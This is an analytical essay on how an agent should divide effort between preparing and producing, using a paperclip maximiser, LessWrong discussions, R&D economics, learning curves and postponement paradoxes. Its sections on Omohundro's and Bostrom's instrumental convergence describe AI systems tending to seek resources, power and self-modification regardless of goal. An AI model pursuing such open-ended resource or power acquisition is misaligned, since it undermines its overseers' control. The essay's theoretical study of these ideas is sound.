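# The Circularity Problem in Dividing an Agent's Effort Between Predicting and Acting

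## The question, and why the obvious answer is circular

An agent with a goal has limited time, so it must divide its effort between production and preparation. Production directly creates what the agent values. Preparation is research, modelling or gathering resources so that later production goes better. The natural rule is to prepare for as long as preparing will be more useful than producing. The circularity problem is that an agent following this rule must predict what its preparation will achieve, and better predictions are one of the main things that preparation supplies. Versions of the problem arise for factories that test their products, firms considering a decision and computer programs that can compute for longer before they act. The simplest version concerns an imaginary machine that makes paperclips.

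A paperclip maximiser, a stock character in writing about artificial intelligence, is an agent whose only goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. In April 2010, a commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, was writing in character as such a machine under the name Clippy. A user called Rain asked Clippy whether a hundred paperclips that last a hundred years are better than one that lasts a hundred thousand years, and whether a paperclip the size of a planet is better than a planet's mass of tiny ones. Rain also asked how much effort Clippy would put into modelling, basic research and gaining power over the universe, instead of making paperclips.

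Clippy dismissed most of this. It said that the number of paperclips was what mattered, and that each finished one went to a safe place where it would stay more or less for ever. Rain asked how much modelling Clippy had done to be sure of that, and whether it would search the stars for self-replicating threats to its hoard or wait until one showed up. Clippy answered that it would do whatever maximised the expected number of paperclips, and that it could give no more specific algorithm without knowing the details of the situation. That answer is correct, but it doesn't specify how much modelling to do or how to work that out.

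Six months later Rain (2010), in *Pathological utilitometer thought experiment*, reported that asking Clippy had not given satisfactory results. The utilitometer is an imaginary device that measures how good the whole history of the universe would be under any choice, such as buying a car or moving to California. Rain badly wanted one. Because it would make every later decision correct, even small steps towards it seemed worth more than almost any ordinary act. Rain recalled once asking how much effort people should put into improving their predictions, given that they would have to predict the answer, and conceding that the question was "circular and unanswerable". Rain thought that anyone who entered the circle started a feedback loop. One reader replied that they had begun building something vaguely similar and had put a lot of time and money into it, with nothing to show for it.

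### Goals, beliefs and expected utility

Clippy's goal is a simple example of a utility function, a fixed rule that gives each outcome a number, where the agent prefers higher numbers. Clippy's utility function counts paperclips. Most actions can turn out in several ways, so the agent compares them by expected utility, the average of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

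EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o runs over its possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. A new machine that yields 1,000 paperclips with probability one half, and 200 otherwise, has an expected utility of 600, so it beats an old machine that always yields 550.

The probabilities an agent holds before it investigates further are its prior. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) stressed that a rational agent represents its preferences and beliefs separately and uses them in different ways. A complete description of what an agent wants is therefore not enough to determine how much it should prepare. Two paperclip maximisers with the same utility function can divide their effort differently because research looks promising under one machine's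 prior and hopeless under the other's.

Nor does the circle come from muddled wants. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the example of a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives round and round, burning time and energy for nothing. Clippy's preferences have no such loop in them, and Rain's question still bites. (Words like "want" are shorthand when the agent is a machine. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, makes the same stipulation: the arguments need only a system that acts as if it had mental states.)

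### Why almost any goal favours some preparation

The classic argument that Clippy has a reason to prepare at all comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, in print 2008). Omohundro argues that goal-seeking systems of any design will tend to model and improve themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently, unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, pointed out that a chess robot whose utility function counts games won against good players would benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors, though neither is part of its goal. Everything an agent does, including computing, uses space, time, matter and energy. With more of these, or better ways of using them, the agent can achieve more of nearly any goal. It uses resources to get a better method only once but benefits from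 it for the rest of its life, so it benefits more the sooner it has the method.

That last step favors preparing before producing only if the lasting benefit outweighs the one-time effort, which it may not if the benefit is small or the agent's life is short. Omohundro allowed for this, writing that a self-improving system has an incentive to remove its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". Whether a machine has any incentive to rewrite its own software is disputed. Doing so may alter its goals by accident, which would be a disaster by the standard of its current goals. Omohundro expected machines to deliberate carefully and then go ahead, whereas Salib rejects the prediction that they will want to improve themselves.

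The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general idea instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims are useful across such a wide range of final goals and situations that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's examples include better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

Bostrom is more explicit than Omohundro about the exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advisers may need little knowledge of its own. If knowledge takes time to acquire or space to store, an agent may do better with less of it. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there permanently and then digests part of its own brain. A technology can also take more resources to develop than it will ever return, particularly for an agent that heavily discounts the future.

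So the same reason to prepare can support very different amounts of preparation. Bostrom notes that agents without easy ways of acquiring resources may often find it not worth any effort to get more. He also describes an agent at the other extreme, whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to keep checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is less useful than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the agent and no other action has a higher expected utility, it never has a reason to stop.

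Omohundro offered a condition that the right amount must satisfy, the resource balance principle, and explained it with the design of a body. If a little more room for the heart would add more expected utility than the same room for the lungs, the designer should shift room from the lungs to the heart until the two gains are equal. The principle also applies to computation and effort. For Clippy, the last hour of research should add as much expected utility as the last hour of making paperclips.

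The user Kingreaper gave the same answer in the discussion under Rain's post, saying that one should stop researching when d(utility)/d(research) is less than d(utility)/d(action). Rain replied "Yes", but complained that everyone seemed to be saying "when you calculate you should do so", as if they could step out of the predicting phase and act.

### Three complaints behind one word

Rain's complaint is easy to share and hard to answer, partly because "circular" covers three separate objections to the rule. An example with small numbers pulls them apart. Kingreaper had remarked that if two years of work makes you 5 per cent better at generating utility, you should stop such work once you have 40 years or fewer left. (This is right if the 40 years are those that remain after the training, since 5 per cent of 40 years is the two years that the training took.)

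A similar calculation applies to a paperclip machine that makes 1,000 paperclips a year and will run for 50 years. If it starts at once, it makes 50,000. If it first studies for two years and raises its output by 5 per cent, it makes 1,050 a year for 48 years, or 50,400 in all, which is 400 more. If studying raised its output by only 4 per cent, the total would be 49,920, which is 80 fewer than if it had started at once.

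**The rule is a standard, not a procedure.** A standard distinguishes right choices from wrong ones, while a procedure is a series of steps that an agent can carry out with the information and time it has. "Choose the plan that yields more paperclips" picks out the machine's right option, which is to study at 5 per cent and produce at 4, but a machine that does not know the percentage cannot apply it. Clippy's reply, the resource balance principle and Kingreaper's inequality are all standards in this sense.

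The objection is true, but on its own it doesn't show that the standard is wrong. "Take the shortest road" is a good standard for a driver without a map, and the lack of a map is no evidence that another road would be better. Still, repeating the standard to Rain doesn't tell Rain how much to prepare.

**The estimate of what prediction is worth is itself a prediction.** The machine has not done the study yet, so its 5 per cent is a forecast, and doing the study may be the best way to test it. This circularity is real, but an agent can start from its prior, and then no step depends on a later one. Suppose the machine gives even odds to an improvement of 10 per cent and to no improvement. Studying then yields either 52,800 paperclips or 48,000, an average of 50,400, which is more than the 50,000 it would make without studying. The machine therefore studies, observes the result and revises its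 forecasts for the next such choice.

However, the answer can be no better than the prior. Had the machine given equal odds to 6 per cent and to zero, the expected result of studying would have been 49,440. The machine would have gone straight to production, and if the true figure was 10 per cent it might never have found out, because only studying would have corrected the forecast. Conversely, a prior that implies a large gain from every further year of study keeps the machine studying, which is Rain's feedback loop. Kingreaper answered that this implication has to be false at some point in a finite life, since "honing your skills until the day you die is always bad". Rain agreed, except where doing nothing and then dying happens to be the best plan.

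Rain also had a more radical doubt, that the remote effects of any act may far outweigh the effects an agent can foresee, which would seem to make every estimate of usefulness meaningless. Kingreaper replied with an example in which a player first lays a coin heads up, gaining 5,000 units of utility, or tails up, losing 5,000. The player then tosses it ten million times, winning or losing 500 on each toss. Luck will typically move the total by about 1.6 million, but laying the coin heads up is still better by 10,000 on average, because the player has no reason to expect the tosses to favour either choice.

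Rain disagreed, arguing that a gain now could mean a loss later or overall. That is possible, but the agent would need some reason to expect it more from one option than from the other. Kingreaper's other reply seems to me to answer this doubt more directly: if unforeseeable effects make it impossible to value any act, they also make it impossible to value building a better predictor. The doubt therefore gives an agent no reason to prefer preparation to production.

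**Working out the right amount uses up effort.** Suppose the machine needs half a year of calculation to find out whether the improvement would be 5 per cent or 4. If it is 5, the machine studies for two years, produces for 47.5 and makes 49,875 paperclips. If it is 4, the machine skips the study, produces for 49.5 years and makes 49,500. Either way, applying the rule accurately leaves it with fewer than the 50,000 paperclips it would have made by starting production on the first day.

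In other cases, the half year of calculation is worthwhile. Suppose the study has an even chance of raising output by 20 per cent or doing nothing. Studying straight away then yields 52,800 paperclips on average, while calculating first yields 53,250. This is a small example of what decision theorists call the value of information. So the machine has to find out which sort of case it is in before it starts to calculate, and that takes effort too.

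An earlier LessWrong post, *How Much Thought* (jimrandomh, 2009), shows how hard this circularity is to avoid. jimrandomh treated thinking time as a budget, like money, and worried about people who cannot keep to it, such as the man who spends ten minutes choosing from a menu when he knows he would be happier talking. To value further thought, the post takes the chance that it will turn a wrong answer into a right one, subtracts the chance that it will do the reverse, and multiplies the result by the loss from a wrong decision. If a wrong choice loses the machine 400 paperclips, and further thought has a 30 per cent chance of correcting an error and a 5 per cent chance of introducing one, the thought is worth 100 paperclips, or about five weeks of production. The thinker should stop once the expected return drops below some threshold.

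The 30 and the 5 are forecasts about the machine's own thinking, and the formula leaves out the time it takes to make them. Under jimrandomh's post, a commenter called gjm objected that deciding how much thought to give a question also takes time and effort, so perhaps that needs a budget as well. This objection threatens a regress, because an agent that treats choosing how to decide as one more decision requiring effort must then choose how to make that decision, and so on. A prior can stop the circle of forecasts because the agent already has it, but it cannot so easily stop the regress, because consulting the prior and working out what it implies is also a calculation that takes time and effort.

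In practice, gjm thought, people cut the series off rather early and do what feels best. The commenter approved of this, but added that people should check now and then whether they are stopping at sensible points. This is plausible for people, who already have feelings about when to stop. But a designer who has to build the stopping point into a machine still needs a reason to choose one level over the next, and judging whether a stopping point is sensible requires judging what further thought would have been worth.

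## A paperclip maker that splits a budget between research and production

If a paperclip maker already knew what every amount of research would achieve, it could use school calculus to work out how much research to do. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, tried this calculation in a 2016 blog post after wondering whether a paperclip maximiser would have any subjective experience. Making paperclips probably takes little computation and research takes a lot, so whether the machine has any experience might depend on how it divides its effort between them.

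In Shlegeris's model, the maker inherits wealth x and wants to turn it into as many paperclips as possible. It spends r on research and the remaining x − r on manufacturing. After that research each paperclip costs c(r), so the number of paperclips is

N(r) = (x − r) / c(r)

The maker cannot invest its wealth to get more, and it has no deadline. It should therefore finish its research before it makes anything, because every paperclip will be cheaper to make afterwards.

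### The best split when the maker knows the cost curve

Moving one more unit of wealth into research shrinks the manufacturing budget by the proportion 1/(x − r). It also lowers the cost of a paperclip by the proportion −c′(r)/c(r), where c′(r) is the rate at which the cost changes as research increases. The maker has the best split when the two are equal:

1/(x − r) = −c′(r)/c(r)

A reader, Chen-Yu Yang, supplied this condition, which applies Omohundro's resource balance principle to paperclips. The condition depends on the percentage by which research cuts the cost. The post and its footnote cover four cost curves.

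Suppose first that c(r) = 1/log r, using the natural logarithm, so that each doubling of research adds the same number of paperclips per unit of wealth. The condition becomes x = r(1 + log r). Its solution is r = x/W(ex), where W is the Lambert function, the inverse of f(w) = we^w. A maker with 100 units spends about 24 of them on research, and a maker with a million spends about 81,000, or 8 per cent. A richer maker does more research in total but spends a smaller share of its wealth on it. Shlegeris wrote that this share "increases like" 1/log x, but 1/log x falls as x grows.

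If c(r) = r^(−1/n), the solution is r = x/(n + 1), so the maker spends the same share of its wealth on research at every level of wealth. With n = 2, for example, quadrupling the research halves the cost, and the share is one third.

If c(r) = 1 + 1/r, no amount of research can bring the cost below 1. The best amount to spend on research is √(x + 1) − 1, which is about 9 units out of 100 but only 999 out of a million.

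Finally, if c(r) = e^(−kr), each extra unit of research cuts the cost by the same percentage. The maker should keep 1/k for manufacturing and spend the rest on research, or do no research if it starts with less than 1/k. With k = 0.1, each unit of research cuts the cost by nearly 10 per cent, and even a maker with a million units should keep only 10 for manufacturing.

| Cost of a paperclip, c(r) | Best amount of research | Share if x = 100 | Share if x = 1,000,000 |
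|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−r/10) | x − 10 | 90% | 99.999% |
| r^(−1/2) | x/3 | 33% | 33% |
| 1/log r | x/W(ex) | 24% | 8% |
| 1 + 1/r | √(x + 1) − 1 | 9% | 0.1% |

Shlegeris concluded that the maker probably does a lot of research if enough research would bring the cost arbitrarily close to zero, and much less otherwise. That is roughly right, but under 1/log r the share of the budget spent on research shrinks even though the cost approaches zero. Multiplying both sides of the condition by r gives a more exact rule. If 1 per cent more research lowers the cost by ε per cent, the best share to spend on research is ε/(1 + ε). Under r^(−1/n), ε is always 1/n. Under the exponential curve, ε rises as research accumulates, and under the other two curves it falls towards zero.

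Shlegeris first guessed that the share would drop quickly as wealth grew, but ended with "I have no idea what the answer to this question is!"

### Choosing a curve before doing the research

The circularity problem arises because c(r) describes the results of research that the maker has not done yet. Suppose a maker with 100 units assumes c(r) = r^(−1/2) and so spends a third of them on research, but the true curve is 1 + 1/r. It makes about 65 paperclips when it could have made 82, a loss of 21 per cent. The reverse mistake yields about 274 paperclips instead of 385, a loss of 29 per cent.

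With a budget of a million units, the same two mistakes reduce output by 33 per cent and 92 per cent. A maker that does too much research loses at most the same share of its output as the share of its budget it spent on research, while one that does too little can miss an improvement of any size. So a maker with a large budget that finds both curves plausible has a reason to lean towards research.

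The maker risks these losses if it commits to a plan and never checks its progress. After 9 units of research, a paperclip would cost about 0.33 under one curve and 1.11 under the other. A maker that had planned to stop at 9 could check its costs, see that it was on the better curve, and continue to 33 without losing anything. The circularity is fairly harmless for this pair of curves, because the research that both plans require also shows which plan is right.

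A temporary plateau and a floor are harder to tell apart. A paperclip maker whose costs have stopped falling may be at either, and its records up to that point could be identical in the two cases. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, describes a plateau in an 1899 study by William Bryan and Noble Harter of people learning telegraphic code. The learners' performance stopped improving for a while, as they moved from handling single letters to words and then phrases, and later it improved again.

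The maker also can't work out its curve by examining its own design, because the curve depends on how common different situations are. In Novikov's model, a learner meets a series of situations, and its level of learning is the probability that it has already mastered the next one. If there are K equally common situations and the learner masters each at first sight, that probability after t trials is 1 − (1 − 1/K)^t, so the gap between it and 1 shrinks exponentially. If a few situations are common and many are rare, the gap shrinks much more slowly, as a power of t.

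Novikov concludes that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on the environment and only secondarily on the learner. A maker would therefore need to know how often each kind of production problem will come up, which is one of the things it would do research to find out. (The model leaves out any transfer of skill between situations, so it probably makes rare problems look harder than they are for a learner that can generalise.)

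### What past research suggests about the curve

If the maker has no research results of its own, it can base its prior on what research has achieved elsewhere. Shlegeris took the logarithmic curve from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields that contain many different problems.

Suppose a field has ten problems that cost 1 unit each to solve, ten that cost 10 and ten that cost 100, and that the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones. A researcher who starts with the easiest pays 10 units for the first ten solutions, 100 for the next ten and 1,000 for the last ten, so each tenfold increase in spending buys about the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt found that a similar pattern holds if researchers pick the best value for money first, and approximately holds if they know nothing and work on everything at once.

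*Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar limit for a designer who generates proposals at random and keeps the best. The expected quality of the best proposal grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of proposals, unless a few rare ones are enormously better than the rest. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 100 proposals averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 averages about 3.9.

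The law has some historical support. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources spent on science grow exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States have followed the same pattern. But Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be better than logarithmic when a field is new and worse when it is nearly exhausted, so a maker would also need to know how far along its field is.

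A maker that accepts the law still needs to know how each solved problem affects production before it can work out its cost curve. If each one adds a fixed number of paperclips per unit of wealth, the curve is 1/log r. If each one cuts the cost by a fixed percentage, as Cotton-Barratt assumes for manufacturing, the curve is r^(−1/n). A maker with a million units of wealth would spend 8 per cent of it on research under the first curve, and a third under the second with n = 2.

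The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how quickly returns diminish in several fields. They describe progress with the equation

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

where A is a measure of productivity such as crop yield, S is the number of researchers, α is a constant, and β measures how much harder further progress becomes as A rises. They did not apply the equation to a lone producer with a budget, but the step is short. For a producer starting from nothing, the equation implies that productivity grows as total research raised to the power 1/β. That is Shlegeris's r^(−1/n) curve with n equal to β, so the best share is 1/(β + 1).

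Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.4 for the American economy as a whole, which would give a research share of 23 per cent. Their two estimates for corn yields, 4.5 and 7.2, would give 18 and 12 per cent. Their estimate for the density of computer chips is only 0.2, which would give 83 per cent.

The figure for chips is surprising, because chips are a well-known example of ideas becoming harder to find. Doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. But density grew about three-million-fold over the same period, so the rise in difficulty was small by comparison. The fact that ideas are getting harder to find is therefore not, by itself, a reason to do little research.

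The difficulty does not always rise steadily, either. For cancer, the years of life saved per published clinical trial rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then fell steeply. A paperclip maker that judged such a field by its first decade would have greatly overestimated what research would yield over the next two decades.

Economists also dispute what these figures measure. Bloom and colleagues infer the flow of ideas from growth in output, yields or chip density. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, counted patents from 1977 onwards across all American firms with employees, and found that patents per research dollar rose. On their estimates, a firm that doubled its research spending would have obtained about 20 per cent more patents at the start of the period and about 39 per cent more by 2016. The link between patents and firms' productivity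 growth remained about as strong, while other influences on growth weakened. Fort and colleagues accept that patents capture only some ideas, so unpatented ideas may still be getting scarcer.

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* attributes slow productivity growth to markets in which more productive firms no longer win customers from less productive ones. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, a Census Bureau working paper on American manufacturing between 1976 and 2018, found that the returns to research rose sharply, but that its results went out of date sooner as technological rivalry grew. By contrast, Lashkari and Pearce (2026) note in *The Productivity Paradox in US Manufacturing* that productivity growth has been close to zero since 2010 even though firms have done more research relative to their size, which suggests research has become less effective.

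This dispute matters for a lone paperclip maker because it has no rivals or customers. If competition and weak markets explain much of the slowdown, estimates of β drawn from economic growth overstate how quickly the returns to the maker's own research would fall, and it should do more research than those estimates imply.

### When making things is also a way of learning

In Shlegeris's model, the maker learns only by doing research, but real producers also learn by producing. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build one more aircraft fell by 20 per cent each time the total number built doubled. According to *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026), the fall in other industries is typically 5 to 30 per cent per doubling.

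Suppose that the first paperclip costs 1 unit and that Wright's 20 per cent applies. A maker that has 100 units and does no research then makes about 500 paperclips, compared with 100 if the cost never changed. Making the early paperclips lowers the cost of later ones, so it is both production and preparation, and the budget no longer divides neatly into r and x − r. The advice to finish all research before making anything may also fail, because some lessons can be learned only through production.

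Even if the maker learns by producing, it still has to forecast whether a unit of budget spent on the factory will teach it more than a unit spent in the laboratory. Learning rates vary a great deal between technologies. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, fitted Wright's law to 51 products and technologies. Their estimates imply that each time cumulative production doubles, costs fall by about 5 per cent for wind turbines, 23 per cent for solar panels and 44 per cent for transistors.

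Lafond and colleagues also worked out how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. In the simplest version of their model, the variance of the error in a forecast τ years ahead, made from m years of data, is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from having misjudged the learning rate. For a ten-year forecast based on five years of data, the terms are 10 and 20, so the misjudged rate accounts for two thirds of the variance. With twenty years of data, they are 10 and 5. The maker can therefore forecast its learning rate well only after many years of production, when it has already spent much of the budget that the forecast was meant to help it divide.

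Even a longer record may not show why costs fell. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's law with a generalised Moore's law, under which costs fall by a constant percentage each year regardless of production. The two laws forecast costs almost equally well across 62 technologies. Production usually grows exponentially, so experience increases steadily with time and the data can hardly separate their effects. Lower costs may also cause production to rise, because lower prices increase demand.

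Why the cost falls hardly matters to someone who only wants to predict next year's price, but it matters a lot to the maker. Making paperclips early is an investment if production itself lowers the cost, but if the cost falls because of other people's research, it just means paying more for each one.

### A small chance of limitless energy

In an aside, Shlegeris considered a maker whose utility function has no upper limit, so that every extra paperclip counts as much as the last. Such a maker might spend its entire wealth looking for a way to control infinite energy, for example by researching perpetual motion machines, because any chance of success above zero gives the search a higher expected utility than ordinary manufacturing. Repeated failures might never convince the maker that the search is hopeless, so it might never stop. Shlegeris left open whether this would be rational.

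The problem also arises when the prize is finite. Suppose a discovery would let the maker produce 10^30 paperclips, and one more unit of research raises the chance of making it by one in 10^15. That unit is worth 10^15 paperclips in expectation, far more than the handful the maker could produce by spending it on production. Philosophers call the willingness to give up any sure gain for a tiny chance of a large enough prize "fanaticism", and there are several replies to it.

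One reply applies only to the infinite prize. If any chance of infinitely many paperclips has infinite expected utility, then spending a penny on the search and the rest on manufacturing has the same expected utility as spending everything on the search. Critics of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness makes it rational to believe in God, make the same point. The maker would need a further rule, such as preferring the plan with the greater chance of success, to justify spending everything on the search.

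Another reply is that the maker should assign smaller probabilities to bigger prizes. If a unit of research raises the chance of success by one in 10^40, even a prize of 10^30 paperclips adds almost nothing to the expected total. This is sensible for perpetual motion, because a great deal of evidence supports the conservation of energy. But the maker's prior must already have this property, and its utility function does not supply it. If the prize is infinite, its expected value is also infinite unless the maker gives it a probability of exactly zero, and an agent that starts from zero can never learn that it was wrong.

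The maker could also ignore any chance below some threshold. This stops the search, but the result depends on how the maker divides up its options. A million independent experiments, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, have about a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success. A maker that considers them one at a time would reject them all, even though running the whole set may be an excellent bet.

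The most direct remedy is a bounded utility function. If utility runs from 0 to 1 and ordinary production would achieve 0.3, a one-in-a-million chance of the best possible outcome adds less than a millionth to expected utility. A designer can build a machine with this bound, but a machine that already values every paperclip equally has no reason to adopt one, because it would be giving up enormous numbers of paperclips by its current standard. A bound also doesn't guarantee that preparation ends, since Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips has a bounded utility function.

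## A producer that can first multiply its resources

Shlegeris's maker could spend its wealth but never increase it. A producer that can reinvest has a much stronger reason to prepare. Suppose a machine can use its equipment either to build more equipment or to make paperclips. Its stock of equipment starts at 1 unit and grows at a continuous rate g while the machine reinvests. While the machine makes paperclips, the stock stays constant and each unit yields one paperclip a year.

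### Growing first when the end date is known

If the machine knows that it will stop working at date T, and it reinvests everything until date s, its total output is

N(s) = e^(gs) × (T − s)

A short delay in switching increases the stock by a fraction g per year of delay and reduces the time left for production by a fraction 1/(T − s) per year of delay. The two effects are equal when T − s = 1/g, so the machine should reinvest everything until time T − 1/g and then only produce.

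Splitting the stock between reinvesting and producing would not help. At date t, a unit of stock can make one paperclip a year or create new stock at the rate g. Each new unit can produce for the remaining T − t years, so it is worth at least T − t paperclips. Reinvesting is therefore better while g(T − t) is above 1, and producing is better after that.

With g at 10 per cent a year and T at 100, the machine switches in year 90. Its stock is then about 8,100, and in the last ten years it makes about 81,000 paperclips, while a machine that produced from the start would make 100. But the better plan makes no paperclips for the first ninety years, so it depends heavily on the end date being right.

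| Plan | End in year 85 | End in year 100 | End in year 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce from the start | 85 | 100 | 115 |
| Plan for year 85 (switch at 75) | 18,080 | 45,200 | 72,320 |
| Plan for year 100 (switch at 90) | 0 | 81,030 | 202,580 |
| Plan for year 115 (switch at 105) | 0 | 0 | 363,160 |

The machine loses a good part of its possible output if the end comes fifteen years later than it planned for, and all of it if the end comes fifteen years early. Even so, planning for year 115 gives the highest expected output of these four plans if the machine counts every paperclip equally and gives each of the three dates a one-in-three chance. That plan has a two-in-three chance of producing no paperclips.

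### Postponing without end

With no end date, there is no best time for the machine to switch, because it can always do better by waiting another year. If it switches a year later than planned, it falls behind at first, but its stock is 10.5 per cent larger, so it catches up after about ten and a half years and stays ahead from then on. The same is true of every further year of delay, yet a machine that always delays makes nothing.

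One might expect danger to cure this, since a machine that could be destroyed at any time has a reason to hurry. It does not if the danger is constant and smaller than the growth rate. Let h be the yearly rate of destruction. The chance of surviving to date s is e^(−hs), and a machine that starts producing then will last another 1/h years on average. Its expected output is therefore

e^((g − h)s) / h

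The expected number of paperclips rises with the waiting time s as long as the yearly risk of destruction h is below the yearly growth rate g. With a risk of 5 per cent and growth of 10 per cent, starting at once yields 20 paperclips on average. Waiting 100 years yields about 2,970 on average, though the machine has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving that long. If the machine always chooses the option with the higher expected output, it will keep waiting until something destroys it, before it has made any paperclips.

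The rule for a known end date, which is to switch when 1/g years are left, helps to explain why. When the date is uncertain, the matching rule is to switch when the machine's expected remaining life falls to 1/g, which works for a machine that wears out. But under a constant risk of 5 per cent, the expected remaining life is 20 years at every age, so it never falls to 10.

Uncertainty about the risk makes the problem worse. If the machine starts with even odds that the risk is 5 or 20 per cent per year, it expects to last 12.5 years. After surviving for ten years, it thinks the lower figure is much more likely and expects to last over 17 more years. The longer it survives, the more reason it has to wait, and only its own destruction would show it that waiting was a mistake.

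No physical stock can grow at 10 per cent a year for ever. At that rate, a gram of machinery would outweigh the Earth after about 640 years. This limit ends postponement, but too late to be much use to a machine with a 5 per cent yearly risk, whose chance of lasting 640 years is about one in 80 trillion.

### Savings that nobody spends

Economists met this problem when they asked how much a society should save for its descendants. Koopmans's 1965 *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* considers a population that grows forever and a planner who gives some weight to the size of each generation. The planner can always increase total utility by further delaying the rewards of the first generations' sacrifice. No best plan exists if every person counts equally, whenever they live.

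Koopmans thought this might shock his colleagues, because it suggested that an open-ended future sets "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought". A planner who wants to treat everyone equally may find that no plan is best by that standard.

Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, explains the pressure to wait. Savings yield a stream of returns, but they also allow a splurge, in which people consume the capital itself. The later the splurge, the more people there are to enjoy it. In the limit, society saves everything and the splurge never happens. Koopmans called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

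Shiell proposes ruling out any plan in which consumption ever falls. A splurge has to end in such a fall, so the rule removes the reason to save for one. The rule works in Shiell's economy because returns to capital diminish, and beyond a certain point more capital no longer raises the consumption each person can sustain. It would not help with the paperclip machine. The machine's output never falls, because it is zero until the machine switches and constant afterwards, and switching later still gives a higher constant output.

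### Trusting a successor to press the button

A similar failure can occur even when waiting brings no benefit. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that wants a certain button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or leave everything, including its own program, as it is. It reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway, so it is fine to wait. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. Eliezer Yudkowsky had described this problem, called the procrastination paradox, in a 2013 note.

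The agent's mistake is to assume that whatever its future self can prove is true, when that future self will use the same proof system. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem goes further. If the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. An agent with blanket trust in its own proofs can therefore prove that any action, including doing nothing, is at least as good as its default.

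An agent that drops this trust and relies only on standard set theory will press the button, but it can't justify rewriting itself in obviously safe ways. Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial remedies. One is to give the agent a stack of proof systems, each trusting only the one below. An agent that starts seven levels up can then rewrite itself only seven times. The other remedy allows any number of rewrites by limiting the trust to claims that a finite calculation could check, such as "up to this date, the AI does not destroy the world". An agent can use this remedy if it discounts later rewards so that their sum is finite.

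The paradox also arises outside formal proofs. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reconstructs it with a chain of agents that use probabilities. The agents can all be certain that somebody will press the button, and their beliefs can be consistent, even though nobody presses it. A commenter pointed out that the chain of reasoning has no base case. If there is a last agent, it has to press the button itself, which justifies the trust of all the others. Another commenter found it hard to care about a puzzle that arises only in infinite situations.

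The growing machine is harder to fix than the agent with the button. A designer could tell the agent with the button to break ties in favour of acting now, because pressing at once is as good as any other plan. That rule would not help the machine, because acting now is worse for it than acting next year. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, describes a case in between, a reservoir of utility that doubles at every step but requires a fixed amount of upkeep. An agent that believes it has unlimited time would keep maintaining the reservoir and never tap it, so the upkeep would leave it worse off than if it had never had one.

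### What the cures cost

The usual solution is to discount, giving less weight to paperclips the later they appear. A discount rate affects the machine's choice just as a yearly risk of destruction does, so the machine stops postponing production only if the discount rate and the risk together exceed the growth rate. Casper makes the same point about learning systems that value future rewards. The total discounted reward does not converge if expected rewards grow faster than the discount shrinks them.

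A discount rate high enough to stop the machine from waiting for ever also greatly reduces its output. At 11 per cent, the machine produces from the first day and never reinvests, even if it knows that it has exactly 100 years, so it makes 100 paperclips instead of 81,000. At 9 per cent and with no end date, it still waits for ever to start producing.

This jump from one extreme to the other comes from the assumption that a large stock grows as fast, in percentage terms, as a small one. In the model in Koopmans's *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (1975), each addition to capital yields less than the one before. Society builds up capital until the return on a further unit falls to the discount rate, then keeps capital at that level. A lower discount rate leads to more capital and higher consumption in the end, but less consumption in the meantime.

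A discount rate can give a sensible answer, but somebody has to choose it. Frank Ramsey, who founded this branch of economics in 1928, rejected discounting on ethical grounds. Koopmans preferred to see what people would do under a given rate before judging it. He accepted that discounting denies distant generations a permanently higher standard of living, and called this "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin." He also showed that the choice of rate may be limited. If the population grows by 3 per cent a year and every person counts, a best plan exists only with a discount rate of at least 3 per cent.

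Under the post on reflective oracles, one participant raised an objection to discounting by asking whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually dies could ever be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. Anyone who discounts has to agree that it could, if it lasted long enough.

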